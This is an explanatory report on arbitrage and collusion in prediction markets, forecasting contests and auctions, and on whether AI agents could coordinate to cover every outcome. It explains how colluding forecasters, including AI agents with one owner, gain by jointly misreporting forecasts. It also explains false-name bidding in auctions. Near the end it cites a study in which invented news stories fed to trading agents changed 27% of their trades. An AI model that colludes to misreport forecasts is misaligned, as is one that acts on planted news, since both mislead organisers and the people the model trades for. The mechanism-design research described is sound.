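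In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for arbitrage in Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could follow each account's purchases. They estimated that traders made a total of $39.6 million in profit from arbitrage.

| Strategy | Estimated profit |
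|---|---|
| Buying NO on every outcome | $17.3 million |
| Buying YES on every outcome | $11.1 million |
| Buying YES and NO on the same outcome for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling YES and NO on the same outcome for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Selling YES or NO on every outcome | $0.6 million |
| Trading related markets against each other | $0.1 million |

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied stricter criteria to the same 12 months and found $291,424, less than a hundredth as much. It found $1.12 million over its whole sample, which covers events listed up to the end of 2025. Only $32,283 of this came from complete sets that traders put together and could hold until the result.

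The rest came from a Polymarket feature that lets traders exchange some NO contracts for cash before the event. In a race between A, B and C, someone with NO on both A and B collects $1 if either wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar in cash plus a YES contract on C pays the same, so Polymarket lets the trader swap the first holding for the second.

Suppose NO on A costs 48 cents and NO on B costs 68 cents, while YES on C sells for 20 cents. The trader spends $1.16, converts the two contracts into $1 and a YES on C, and sells the YES. That brings in $1.20 within seconds, for a profit of 4 cents before fees. A trader holding a complete set of YES contracts has no equivalent way to turn it into cash early.

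### Why the estimates differ

Saguillo and colleagues grouped all the purchases an account made within 950 blockchain blocks, or roughly half an hour to an hour. They counted a profit if the contracts together cost less than their guaranteed payout. But a trader who buys the contracts at different times may not have found an arbitrage.

For example, someone buys YES at 40 cents because they expect good news. Half an hour later the news arrives, YES rises to 55 cents, and the trader buys NO at 45 cents to lock in the gain. The pair cost 85 cents and will pay $1, so the method would count 15 cents of arbitrage profit. But the trader made a risky bet that happened to succeed, like the two agents in the earlier example who waited between purchases. The method doesn't subtract the losses of traders whose price moved the other way.

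The method also includes sets that lack some unlikely outcomes, after adding an estimated price for the missing contracts. A trader who buys YES on all but a few unlikely outcomes will usually make a small profit, but will lose the whole stake if one of the missing outcomes occurs.

Gebele and colleagues accepted a conversion only if the trader had acquired all the necessary NO contracts in the previous ten seconds or so. For sets without a conversion, they required a contract on every active outcome, all bought within ten minutes. They also left out trades in YES and NO on the same outcome, which account for $10.6 million of the larger estimate.

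They had good reason to leave these out. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, so the two order books should mirror each other. Gebele and colleagues checked more than 308 million messages from Polymarket's data feed over a week in May 2026 and found only 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to the feed. If the books worked the same way in 2024, a trader could rarely have bought YES and NO together for less than $1 at the same moment. Most of that $10.6 million would then be profit from price movements.

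The stricter figure probably misses some real arbitrage, such as sets that a patient trader built over 15 minutes. It also includes Gebele and colleagues' estimates of the value of contracts that traders kept after converting, so it isn't all cash profit. It is still the better guide to what full cover can earn, because most of the trades in it were close enough together for the trader to know the profit in advance.

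Covering every outcome earned about $238,000 of that smaller total over the whole sample. Conversions of complete NO sets made $205,531 of this, and complete sets without a conversion made $32,283. The other $880,000 came mainly from converting NO contracts on some of the outcomes and then selling or holding the YES contracts received in return.

Gebele and colleagues excluded one group of trades that looked suspicious. On December 12, 2025, three addresses made 75 conversions in seven minutes for an estimated profit of $381,748. Prices just before and after were close to 50 cents, so the market as a whole wasn't mispriced. The researchers suggest the trades may have been coordinated transfers, in which case the money moved from one participant to another.

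### Competition for small profits

A few traders made much of the profit. In the larger estimate, the top ten accounts made about $8.2 million, or 21% of the total. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, a number that suggests a program placed the orders. In the stricter estimate, the top ten addresses made about 75% of the profit from conversions.

The median profit on each conversion has also fallen. Gebele and colleagues put it at about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents from late 2024 through 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Unprofitable conversions became more common over the same period. Competition is the most likely explanation, although changes in the mix of markets could have contributed. Traders also made little on the sets they assembled without converting, an average of $4.84 on each of the 5,923 profitable ones in the order-book sample.

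Gebele and colleagues reconstructed Polymarket's order books for sampled hours in April and May 2026 to measure how long the gaps last. They found 2,098 episodes in which YES contracts were too cheap compared with NO contracts, and only 36 in which NO contracts were too cheap. Traders can use the conversion feature to profit immediately from cheap NO contracts, which probably explains why those gaps are rare.

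Their duration analysis covers 624 episodes, of which 366 were open near both the start and the end of the sampled hour and so lasted at least 50 minutes. Among the episodes that clearly began and ended within the hour, the median duration was 16 seconds for cheap YES contracts and 8 seconds for cheap NO contracts, though the NO figure is based on only five episodes.

Many of the gaps that last as long as 50 minutes may be too small to justify waiting for the payout. Someone who buys a complete YES set can't collect the $1 until the result is known. A set that costs 99 cents nine months before an election earns about 1.3% a year, so a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would ignore it.

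An exchange can reduce this cost by changing its rules. Gebele and colleagues built a working prototype of the missing conversion, which would let traders turn a complete set of YES contracts into cash at once. Kalshi already releases some of the money tied up in contracts on mutually exclusive outcomes. These features let traders who cover every outcome reuse their money, but all such traders benefit equally, so the price gaps should close sooner.

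### Contracts on related events

A trader can sometimes build a guaranteed payout from contracts in different markets. Suppose team A plays team B at basketball. One contract pays $1 if A wins, and another pays $1 if B wins or if B loses by exactly one point. At least one of them must pay, so the pair works like a complete set. Both pay if A wins by exactly one point. A trader who buys the pair for 99 cents makes at least a cent.

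Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, searched for both kinds of arbitrage in 75 million snapshots of the order books for 173 NBA games played in February and March 2026.

| | Both sides of one market | Pairs of related markets |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes before or during a game | 7 | 290 |
| Median duration | 3.6 seconds | 16 seconds during games |
| Typical return | 11% | 1% |

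Someone who spent up to $100 on each of the seven episodes in single markets would have earned $210 in total, mostly from one game. The episodes may not have been real opportunities, because Gebele and colleagues traced similar mismatches to errors in the data feed. But Cheng and colleagues took a snapshot only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so they would have missed many shorter episodes.

Gaps between related markets were more common, especially in the last minutes of a game, when a single basket could change several prices. But in 77% of these cases, an average of only about 15 contracts was available, for a profit of about 15 cents at the typical return of 1%. The double payout never occurred.

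Each basketball game has a few dozen related markets. In *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched far more markets and identified 1.9 million logical relations covering more than 255,000 contracts. For example, a team can't win a final without reaching it, so a contract on winning should never cost more than one on reaching the final.

Shi and colleagues devised a general test that first lists what each contract would pay in every logically possible outcome. If no set of probabilities for those outcomes could produce the current prices, some combination of trades must make a sure profit, and an optimisation program then finds the best one.

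In a simulation using Polymarket's recorded order books, a trader who bought every outcome would have earned 3.5% a week after fees. If the trader could compound that return for a year, their money would grow to about six times the starting amount.

The 3.5% return assumes an ideal trader, who takes every contract on offer at every opportunity and reuses the money whenever a bet settles. In practice, a rival would often buy first, or a seller would withdraw an offer after the trader had bought only some of the contracts. The 3.5% also counts only combinations that had already settled, so it may leave out some that tie up money for longest. Because the supply at each price is limited, a trader with ten times as much money couldn't expect ten times the profit.

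A supposed relation between markets can be wrong. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to find related markets on the 2024 US elections. It produced 374 pairs that passed an automatic check, but only 13 survived a manual review. In many of the others, the model had confused different contests, such as the popular vote and the electoral college. Someone who traded on a mistaken relation would hold a risky bet while believing the profit was certain.

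Newer AI models should make fewer of these mistakes. AI agents can help traders most by reading the rules of thousands of contracts and noticing when two contradict each other, which takes much more work than adding up four prices. Shi and colleagues find that gaps last longer, and fewer traders exploit them, where the relations between contracts are harder to discover. As more traders use AI to look for these relations, that advantage will probably shrink too.

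### Parlays

A parlay is a single bet on several events that pays only if all of them turn out as predicted. Parlays are the prediction market bets most like a lottery, because the number of possible outcomes doubles with each added event. Ten games have 1,024 possible combinations of winners, and 20 games have more than a million.

Kalshi introduced parlays in late September 2025, and within about six months they made up roughly 22% of its trading volume, according to *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026). In one week of September 2026, customers made 11.4 million trades in 5.76 million different parlays, or about two per parlay.

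Buying every combination in a lottery is most profitable when there are roughly two tickets per combination. This ratio doesn't matter on Kalshi, because parlay contracts, like its other contracts, pay a fixed $1.

Covering every combination in a parlay is a worse deal than covering a single event because the margin on each game compounds. Suppose each side of five evenly matched games costs 51 cents, so that both sides of one game cost $1.02. If the price of each parlay is the product of its five parts, each costs about 3.45 cents, and buying all 32 combinations would cost about $1.10 for a payout of $1.

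Real parlay prices don't follow such a simple rule. Federal regulation prevents the exchanges from taking the other side of a bet, so a customer asks for a price and outside trading firms offer one. Covers' *How the Risky Business of Prediction Market Parlays Works* (2026) calls this a booming but risky business. The firms see each request before they quote, so they can charge more for a combination they are unsure about.

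With so many prices, some are bound to be inconsistent. For example, a parlay on A and B both winning and another on A winning and B losing together pay $1 whenever A wins. If the two parlays cost 30 and 25 cents, and a contract on A losing costs 43 cents, a trader can buy all three for 98 cents and be sure of receiving $1, which is the same complete-set arbitrage as before.

Moshrefi and colleagues tested what would happen if an exchange priced parlays automatically. They replayed Kalshi trades from 83 basketball games through separate logarithmic market makers, one for each combination of events. These market makers lost $174,050, while a design that shared information between the markets made $31. The result shows how much badly linked prices could cost an exchange, but the losses came from trades in particular parlays. A customer who bought a complete set from any one of the market makers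 would still have paid $1.

Some contracts are also poor value on average. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million trades on Kalshi and found that sports prices differ systematically from true probabilities. To profit from these differences, a trader has to buy the underpriced contracts and avoid the others, as the racetrack teams do.

### Prediction products with a shared pool

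The lottery advantage could exist in a prediction product that divided its stakes among the winners. Kalshi and Polymarket don't work this way, and no large prediction exchange appears to offer such pools in 2026. Existing pools tend to have too few outcomes or too high a take for buying every outcome to pay.

PancakeSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a small pool in which players bet on whether a coin's price will be higher or lower in five minutes. It takes 3% of the stakes and divides the rest among the winners. Under the earlier formula for racetrack pools, the gain from random gaps in the crowd's bets is about (n − 1)/c, where n is the number of outcomes and c is the number of equal-sized bets. With two outcomes, the gain exceeds a 3% take only if there are fewer than about 33 bets. Even then, it would be only a fraction of one player's stake.

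Football pools have enough outcomes. In Sweden's Stryktipset, players predict a home win, a draw or an away win in each of 13 matches, which gives 1,594,323 combinations. But the operator keeps about 35% of the stakes, well above the roughly 23% that buying every combination can overcome without a carryover.

Football results aren't equally likely either, so a syndicate would do better to wait for a large carryover and cover only the more likely combinations, as in a Pick 5. An exchange could create a similar opportunity by pooling the stakes on ten-game parlays, with 1,024 combinations and a take of a few per cent. If only a few thousand people bet, they would leave many combinations uncovered, and a coordinated group could profit by covering them.

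## Can cooperating participants also beat forecasting contests and auctions?

Cooperating participants can often beat forecasting contests and auctions, but rarely by covering every outcome. Some forecasting contests pay people for the accuracy of their stated probabilities, and many auctions set the price from competing bids. Both are designed for participants who act independently. A group can profit in a contest by misreporting its forecasts, or in an auction by holding back bids that would raise the price or by posing as several bidders. The lowest-unique-bid auction, an unusual format, is the only one where a group gains as a lottery syndicate does, by covering many options at once.

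### Forecasters who agree on a false report

An organiser who wants honest forecasts can pay for them with a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the stated probability and what then happens. A common choice is the quadratic rule, which Brier published in 1950. A forecaster who states a probability p receives:

1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens

1 − 2p² if it does not

Suppose the payments are in dollars and forecaster A believes the event has a 90% chance. By A's estimate, reporting 90% earns an average of 82 cents, while reporting 100% earns 80 cents and reporting 70% earns 74 cents. The honest report has the highest average payment whatever a forecaster believes. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

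Chun and Shachter (2012) proved in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that forecasters who disagree lose the incentive to be honest when they can cooperate. Suppose forecaster A believes the chance of an event is 90% and forecaster B believes it is 50%. They agree to both report the average, 70%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| A reports 90% | $0.98 | −$0.62 |
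| B reports 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Honest total | $1.48 | −$0.12 |
| Total if both report 70% | $1.64 | $0.04 |
| Gain from cooperating | $0.16 | $0.16 |

The pair gain 16 cents whatever happens, so this is arbitrage. If the event happens, A earns 82 cents instead of 98, while B earns 82 cents instead of 50. To split the gain equally, B must then pay A 24 cents, which leaves each of them 8 cents ahead. If the event doesn't happen, A must pay B 56 cents. Two strangers would have to trust each other to make these payments, but two AI agents with the same owner would not need that trust.

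The gain comes from the squares in the formula, which punish one large error more than two medium ones. If the event happens, the honest reports are off by 0.1 and 0.5, and the squares of these errors add up to 0.26. Two errors of 0.3 have squares that add up to only 0.18. For any number of forecasters who report their average, the group's gain is:

2 × sum of (each forecaster's belief − the average belief)²

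Two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 20% and 80% would gain 36 cents by both reporting 50%. They would gain only 4 cents if their estimates were 40% and 60%, and nothing if they agreed.

A and B would make a sure gain with any common report from about 64% to 72.8%, not just the average. Chun and Shachter found similar opportunities under the other two standard scoring rules, the logarithmic and the spherical. Under the spherical rule, however, the simple average doesn't always work.

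This gain and the lottery syndicate's both come from convexity. A syndicate makes its tickets as different as possible, while the forecasters profit by replacing their differing reports with identical ones. Unlike the syndicate, the forecasters are certain to gain.

### Who pays for the forecasters' gain?

If the organiser pays each forecaster separately, the extra 16 cents comes from the organiser, who also gets worse information, because two forecasters who disagree appear to agree when both report 70%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, add that the organiser can no longer learn which forecaster is more accurate, or give more weight to the one it trusts. An organiser who only wanted the simple average would still get it, and would lose only the extra money.

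Some contests finance themselves by paying each participant their own score minus the average score of all participants, so the payments add up to zero. A group that cooperates gains at the expense of the other participants. Chun and Shachter show that the group's gain is the amount from the formula above multiplied by the share of the contest that the group does not control.

Suppose 100 people enter such a contest with equal stakes. Half put the probability at 90% and half at 50%, and the cooperating group draws its members equally from both halves.

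| Group size | Group's total gain | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.16 | 7.8 cents |
| 10 | $0.72 | 7.2 cents |
| 50 | $2.00 | 4.0 cents |
| 90 | $0.72 | 0.8 cents |
| 100 | $0 | 0 |

The total is largest when the group makes up half the contest. The syndicate in the racetrack calculation likewise gained most when its stake equalled the crowd's. In both cases, a larger group has more to gain from cooperating but fewer outsiders to profit from.

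The forecasters don't need to know that they are part of a group. Chun and Shachter describe a website that collects people's forecasts and promises to pay each person exactly what that forecast would have earned. If A and B signed up, the website could submit 70% twice, pay them as promised and keep the 16 cents, without knowing anything about the event. Someone who owned several AI forecasters could do the same whenever they disagreed.

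Prediction markets are less exposed to cooperating groups. Hanson's automated market maker, described earlier, in effect pays each trader for improving on the previous trader's forecast. Chun and Shachter prove that a group can still gain, but only if an outsider trades before each member and the outsiders ignore the members' trades. Real traders react to prices, so a group could seldom count on these conditions, which Chun and Shachter call "rather strong".

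### A payment rule that removes the sure gain

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could rule out this kind of arbitrage. Neyman and Roughgarden found one. With only two forecasters, the solution is simple: pay each the difference between their own score and the other's. The two payments always cancel, so the pair can't increase their total. With three or more, two of them could still gain at the expense of the rest, so the rule needs extra terms. For m forecasters, each receives:

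own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average forecast + α × the others' average probability for the outcome that occurred

The organiser sets the constant α in advance and can choose any negative number. A forecaster's own report appears only in the first term, so a forecaster acting alone still does best by reporting honestly.

The second term cancels what a group gains by averaging. Suppose a third forecaster, C, reports 60%, and the event happens. When A and B switch from honest reports to 70% each, their combined scores rise from $1.48 to $1.64. Their combined deductions for the others' average forecasts rise by the same $0.16, from $5.88 to $6.04. The same happens if the event doesn't occur. These payments are negative, but the organiser can add a fixed amount to everyone's payment without changing the incentives.

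A and B can therefore change their total only by changing the average of their reports. The α term ensures that any such change loses them money under at least one outcome. Without it, two forecasters could sometimes gain without risk in the rare case where all the others gave some outcome zero probability.

The rule still allows a group to raise its average payment by taking a risk. Neyman and Roughgarden call this expected arbitrage. Suppose three forecasters all believe the chance is 50%, and α is too close to zero to matter. If they report honestly, each receives −$1.50 whatever happens. If they all report 100%, each receives −$3 if the event happens and +$3 if it doesn't, an average of zero. The false report earns each of them $1.50 more on average because the rule deducts four times the score of the others' average forecast, so each forecaster profits when the others are badly wrong.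 Like a syndicate that buys every lottery ticket, they can expect to gain from the strategy but may lose.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) also proposes a way to prevent this. The organiser pairs the forecasters at random and pays each the difference between their score and their partner's. The proof covers only collusion between the two members of a pair, not collusion among forecasters in different pairs.

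Suppose A and B enter a contest with two outsiders and both report 70%. The draw pairs them with each other one time in three, and then they gain nothing. Otherwise each faces an outsider, and together they gain 16 cents. The pair never loses, and its average gain is about 11 cents. Edwards's other design places the forecasters in a random ring and compares each with the one before. The pair's average gain is the same, but it loses in some draws.

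### One bettor among people who disagree

In a wagering mechanism, people stake money on their forecasts, and the organiser redistributes the stakes according to accuracy. Vaughan, Chen and colleagues, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, derive a version called Brier betting from a modified pari-mutuel market. Each person's profit or loss is:

stake × (own score − average score of all participants, weighted by their stakes)

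The score here is 1 minus the squared error, so it lies between 0 and 1, and nobody can lose more than their stake. Splitting a stake among several accounts with the same forecast earns the same as using one account.

Chen, Devanur and colleagues found in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that a single participant can still make a sure profit. Suppose A, B and C stake $100 each. A reports 90% and B reports 50%. C knows nothing about the event but reports their average, 70%.

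| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| A's profit or loss | +$10.67 | −$29.33 |
| B's profit or loss | −$13.33 | +$26.67 |
| C's profit | +$2.67 | +$2.67 |

This comes closer to full cover than any other forecasting scheme. C has no opinion about the outcome and profits whichever way it goes, but only because the others' forecasts are spread out. C's profit is certain, though, and needs no large stake. Unlike a lottery syndicate, C needs a good idea of what the others will report. In a contest with sealed forecasts, C would have to guess the average, and a guess between 64% and 72.8% would be good enough.

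Chen and colleagues fix this by comparing each person's score with the score of the others' average forecast, instead of the average of the others' scores. C's forecast equals the average of A's and B's, so C now earns nothing. In this example, the organiser keeps $4 whatever happens, which consists of the $2.67 that C earned before and 67 cents each from A and B.

The repair stops a single bettor from profiting without risk, but not a group. If A and B also reported 70%, all three forecasts would match and nobody would win or lose anything. A and B would together be $4 better off than if they had been honest, at the organiser's expense.

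Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that both schemes have another weakness, because people can lose only a small part of their stake. One of their solutions turns the payouts into tickets for a draw in which the winner takes the whole pot. In the original example, C would have a 34.2% chance of winning the $300 pot and would otherwise lose the $100 stake. This counts as removing the arbitrage because C can now lose money, but C's average profit is still $2.67.

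Designers have begun to adapt these schemes to AI forecasters. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) lists the absence of arbitrage among the properties such a scheme should have.

### Bidding rings

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder acting alone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

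Suppose three people bid for a painting that is worth $100, $80 and $50 to them. If all three bid honestly, the first wins and pays $80, for a gain of $20. Now suppose the first two form a bidding ring, a group that agrees not to compete. The second stays out, so the first pays only $50. The ring saves $30 at the seller's expense, and the first bidder might give the second $15 of that.

The second bidder has little reason to break the agreement. The first still bids $100, so the second would have to pay $100 to win a painting they value at $80. A ring is harder to hold together when the winner pays their own bid. The first bidder would then want to bid just over $50, so the second could win the painting by bidding slightly more.

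The ring saves money only if its members include the two highest bidders. If the third person had valued the painting at $90, the first would have paid $90 with or without the ring. A seller can also limit the ring's savings by setting a minimum price. Chun and Shachter cite earlier findings by economists that cooperation among bidders affects the best minimum price and is hard to detect and prove.

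Like a lottery syndicate, a bidding ring follows a common plan and shares its profits, but it makes money by placing fewer bids, whereas the syndicate places more bets than anyone else. The ring's profit comes from the seller, who has no guaranteed take like the lottery operator's.

Sharing the savings is difficult when people can join under several names. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives the example of a $10 reward split equally among participants, where each identity costs 10 cents to create. If there are three other participants, a person earns $2.40 with one identity and $3.80 with two, after paying for the identities.

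To remove this temptation, a group must pay out less in total as more people claim a share. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that, if identities may be free to create, the group can distribute at most n/2^(n−1) of the reward, where n is the number of claimants. Three claimants could receive 75% of it, but ten could receive only about 2%. They also prove that no ring of anonymous bidders in a second-price auction can be both efficient and safe from false identities. One owner with ten AI agents avoids the problem because all the savings go to the same account.

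### Bidding under false names

Bidding under false names gives no advantage in an ordinary second-price auction of one item, because an extra bid from the same person can only raise the price. It can help when an auction sells several items together.

The best-known design for such sales is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which accepts bids on combinations of items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids. Each winner then pays the amount by which their presence reduces the total value that the other bidders get.

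Suppose an auction sells two items. A rival bids $10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. Another bidder values the pair at $9 and has no use for a single item. If this bidder bids those true values, the rival wins.

Instead, the bidder enters under two names and bids $9 under each, for a different item. The two bids total $18 and beat the rival's $10. Without the first bid, the rival would win the pair, and the others would get $10 in value. With it, the others get $9, the value claimed in the second bid. The bidder therefore pays the $1 difference under the first name and, by the same calculation, $1 under the second. The bidder gets the pair for $2 and gains $7, even though the rival valued the pair more.

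This is not a sure profit, because the price depends on what the rival bids.

| Rival's bid for the pair | Bidder's gain if honest | Total paid under two names | Gain or loss under two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $1 | $0 | +$9 |
| $10 | $0 | $2 | +$7 |
| $13 | $0 | $8 | +$1 |
| $16 | $0 | $14 | −$5 |
| $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bidder loses money if the rival bids between $13.50 and $18, because the false bids still win but their prices add up to more than $9. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) also gives one example where the tactic cuts the bidder's payment from 0.8 to 0.6 and another where it leaves the bidder worse off.

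The bidder wants both items and profits by hiding that one person is behind both bids. Each name's inflated bid reduces the harm that the other appears to do, which lowers the other's price. This differs from full cover, even though the two names together bid on everything for sale.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, show that even a bidder who would win under one name can gain by using several. In their example, a bidder values each of two items at $7, and a rival offers $12 for the pair. The bidder would pay $12 under one name but only $10 under two. They describe false-name bidding as a restricted form of collusion that is easier than the usual kind, since another email address costs almost nothing.

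They also prove that no auction of this kind can always give the items to the people who value them most and also make false names pointless. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna report an earlier finding that, under mild assumptions, an auction of m items that protects against false names can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the greatest possible total value, which is two-thirds for two items and 18% for ten.

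The VCG auction is safe in some simpler cases, such as a sale of identical items in which nobody values an extra item more than the one before. The attack in the example works because the rival wants both items or neither, so an auctioneer who accepted only bids that meet that condition on values would prevent it.

Limits on spending can also help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*, study an auction in which the price rises gradually and bidders have fixed budgets. A bidder secures part of the supply whenever the other bidders together want less than all of it. They prove that a bidder can't gain by splitting into several accounts if the accounts' declared budgets total no more than the bidder's real budget. An exchange can enforce this condition by collecting the money in advance, without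 checking identities. The proof covers one bidder with many accounts, so it doesn't rule out gains by separate bidders who collude.

### Lowest-unique-bid auctions

A lowest-unique-bid auction is closer to a lottery than to an ordinary auction. Bidders name amounts in cents without seeing one another's bids, and the person with the lowest bid that nobody else made wins the prize. If no bid is unique, nobody wins. In an example from *Lowest Unique Bid Auctions with Resubmission Opportunities* (2017), the only unique bids are 3, 6 and 8 cents, so the person who bid 3 cents wins.

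*Lowest Unique Bid Auctions* (Scarsini, Solan and Vieille, 2010) describes popular internet versions of these auctions in which each bid has a fixed cost and people may place as many as they like. A syndicate can therefore bid every amount in a range without using false names.

Suppose a syndicate bids every amount from 1 to 15 cents. Its bid is unique at any of these amounts that the crowd has missed. Nobody in the crowd can have a lower unique bid, because the syndicate has also bid every lower amount. The syndicate therefore wins unless the crowd has bid on all 15 amounts. As in a lottery, it profits because people who choose independently leave some options uncovered.

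*Rationality, irrationality and escalating behavior in lowest unique bid auctions* (2011) models an auction with 100 opponents, who can bid from 1 to 1,000 and choose low numbers more often. The prize is worth 10,000, or $100 if each unit is a cent. The following original calculation uses these figures and assumes that opponents choose 1 cent twice as often as 2 cents and ten times as often as 10 cents. Each opponent places one bid, and each bid costs $1.

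| Amounts the syndicate bids | Cost | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cents only | $1 | 8% | $7 |
| 1 to 5 cents | $5 | 11% | $6 |
| 1 to 10 cents | $10 | 68% | $58 |
| 1 to 15 cents | $15 | 96% | $81 |
| 1 to 20 cents | $20 | Over 99% | $80 |

The best single bid, 7 cents, rarely wins, but the syndicate wins nearly every time if it covers the lowest 15 amounts. It could save a little more by leaving out 1 and 2 cents, because so many people choose those amounts that a bid on either is very unlikely to be unique.

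High fees protect this auction less than a high take protects a lottery, because a syndicate needs only a small fraction of the possible bids. At $5 a bid, the opponents alone would pay $500 for a chance at a $100 prize, yet a syndicate that covered every bid from 1 to 13 cents would still expect to make about $25.

The syndicate's advantage shrinks if its opponents place more bids. If each opponent placed ten bids and each bid cost $1 to place, the syndicate would have to bid every amount from 1 to 70 cents to have a 96% chance of winning, and its expected profit would fall to about $26. If each bid cost $2, the same plan would lose money.

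A second syndicate would do more damage here than in a lottery, where the two would share the prize. If both syndicates bid every amount from 1 to 15 cents, they cancel each other's bids and lose their fees, and the prize can go to someone who bid 16 cents.

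## Can AI agents coordinate well enough to cover every outcome?

AI agents with the same owner can easily cover every outcome if the owner gives each agent a list of tickets to buy. Without a list, copies of one AI model tend to choose the same options, which leaves other outcomes uncovered. Agents with different owners also need a reason to trust one another, because whichever agent holds the winning ticket could keep the prize.

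The 1,000-number lottery described earlier shows how much agents gain by dividing the tickets well. Suppose ten agents have $100 each, and each buys every number in a different block of 100. As before, the crowd buys 1,000 random tickets, and the lottery has no take or carryover. This original calculation gives the group's expected return.

| How the agents choose their blocks | Numbers covered, on average | Group's expected return |
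|---|---|---|
| From a shared list, so every block is different | 1,000 | +26% |
| Two agents take the same block by mistake | 900 | +16% |
| Each agent picks a block at random | 651 | −11% |
| All ten agents take the same block | 100 | −82% |

Agents that pick at random miss about a third of the numbers and do nearly as badly as the crowd, which loses 14%. The group would still expect to earn 5% with two duplicated blocks, but would expect to lose 5% with three.

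### Which costs does AI lower?

A short program can list every combination in a lottery, and one person with enough money can use an ordinary program to buy complete sets of prediction-market contracts, so neither task requires AI. Several agents are useful when the work is too much for one, when each account has a spending limit, or when the money belongs to different people who each have an agent.

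AI probably helps most with finding opportunities, such as contracts whose prices are inconsistent with one another. It can also write the software that places the orders, although it may run no faster than software a person wrote. Negotiation should become easier too, because agents acting for thousands of small investors could agree on stakes and shares much faster than Mandel could recruit his backers.

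The other obstacles remain. A syndicate would still have to pay for every ticket, and a complete set would tie up the buyer's money until the result. An exchange that checks identities opens accounts for people and companies, so a hundred agents with one owner don't become a hundred customers. Operators can also refuse to cooperate, as Bates did in Ireland when he switched off the terminals.

### How do AI agents trade in prediction markets now?

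Ordinary investors can already use AI agents to trade on Kalshi. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a product that the investing app Public launched in September 2026. A customer describes a strategy, and the agent turns it into fixed rules. Once the customer approves the rules, they run as ordinary code that can't trade outside the chosen conditions. Kalshi supplies the contracts and handles the trades.

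In this product, the AI helps write the strategy but doesn't make new decisions while the strategy runs. A rule for buying cheap complete sets would be simple to write, but many of the price gaps described earlier lasted only seconds, so the customer would be competing with specialised trading programs.

AI models that chose their own trades have done badly. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tested models in live trading and gave them tools to search the web and buy contracts on either side of a market. On Kalshi, six leading models started with $10,000 each and traded for 57 days. All six lost money, between 16% and 31% of their starting balance (*Beyond Forecasting*, 2026). *Prediction Arena* appeared in April 2026, and newer models may do better.

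Fees explain some of the difficulty. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past Kalshi order books for cryptocurrency, weather and sports markets to test an agent that traded at random, an agent built on the small model GPT-4.1 nano, and a conventional rule that bets on prices returning to their average. It found that trading while ignoring fees could do poorly, but that conventional strategies that accounted for fees could stay competitive when prices moved a lot.

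Tests on old data can also make an agent look better than it is, because the model may have learned during training how the events turned out. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, cites a study of this effect in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% on data from after the models' training. The survey also cites a study in which researchers fed invented news stories to trading agents, and 27% of the stories changed a trade.

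These results mostly measure how well agents predict events or prices. A trader who buys a complete set doesn't need to predict anything, so the losses on Kalshi don't show that AI agents would fail at this kind of arbitrage, but they show that an agent shouldn't make up for missing contracts by guessing which outcome will win.

### Why do copies of a model choose the same option?

Two identical agents with the same information have no basis for choosing differently except chance. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, work out how far chance can take them. If two agents choose independently among K options using the same probabilities, they pick different options at most 1 − 1/K of the time. For N agents, the chance that all of them choose differently is at most:

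(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For the ten agents and ten blocks in the lottery example, this comes to about 1 in 2,800. The limit assumes that each agent is equally likely to choose any option. Agents that share a preference for some options choose the same one more often.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 games. Each model played against copies of itself and was told so, but the copies couldn't communicate and each game had only one round. In one game, both players gained by choosing different actions. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to +1 for the best, with 0 for the result that game theory predicts without coordination.

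Several small open models scored below −0.5 in this game, which means the two players usually chose the same action. The same models did well when both players gained by matching. Gemma 3 12B, for example, was among the worst at choosing differently but did well in a game that rewarded mutual cooperation. The 11 open models ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones weren't consistently better.

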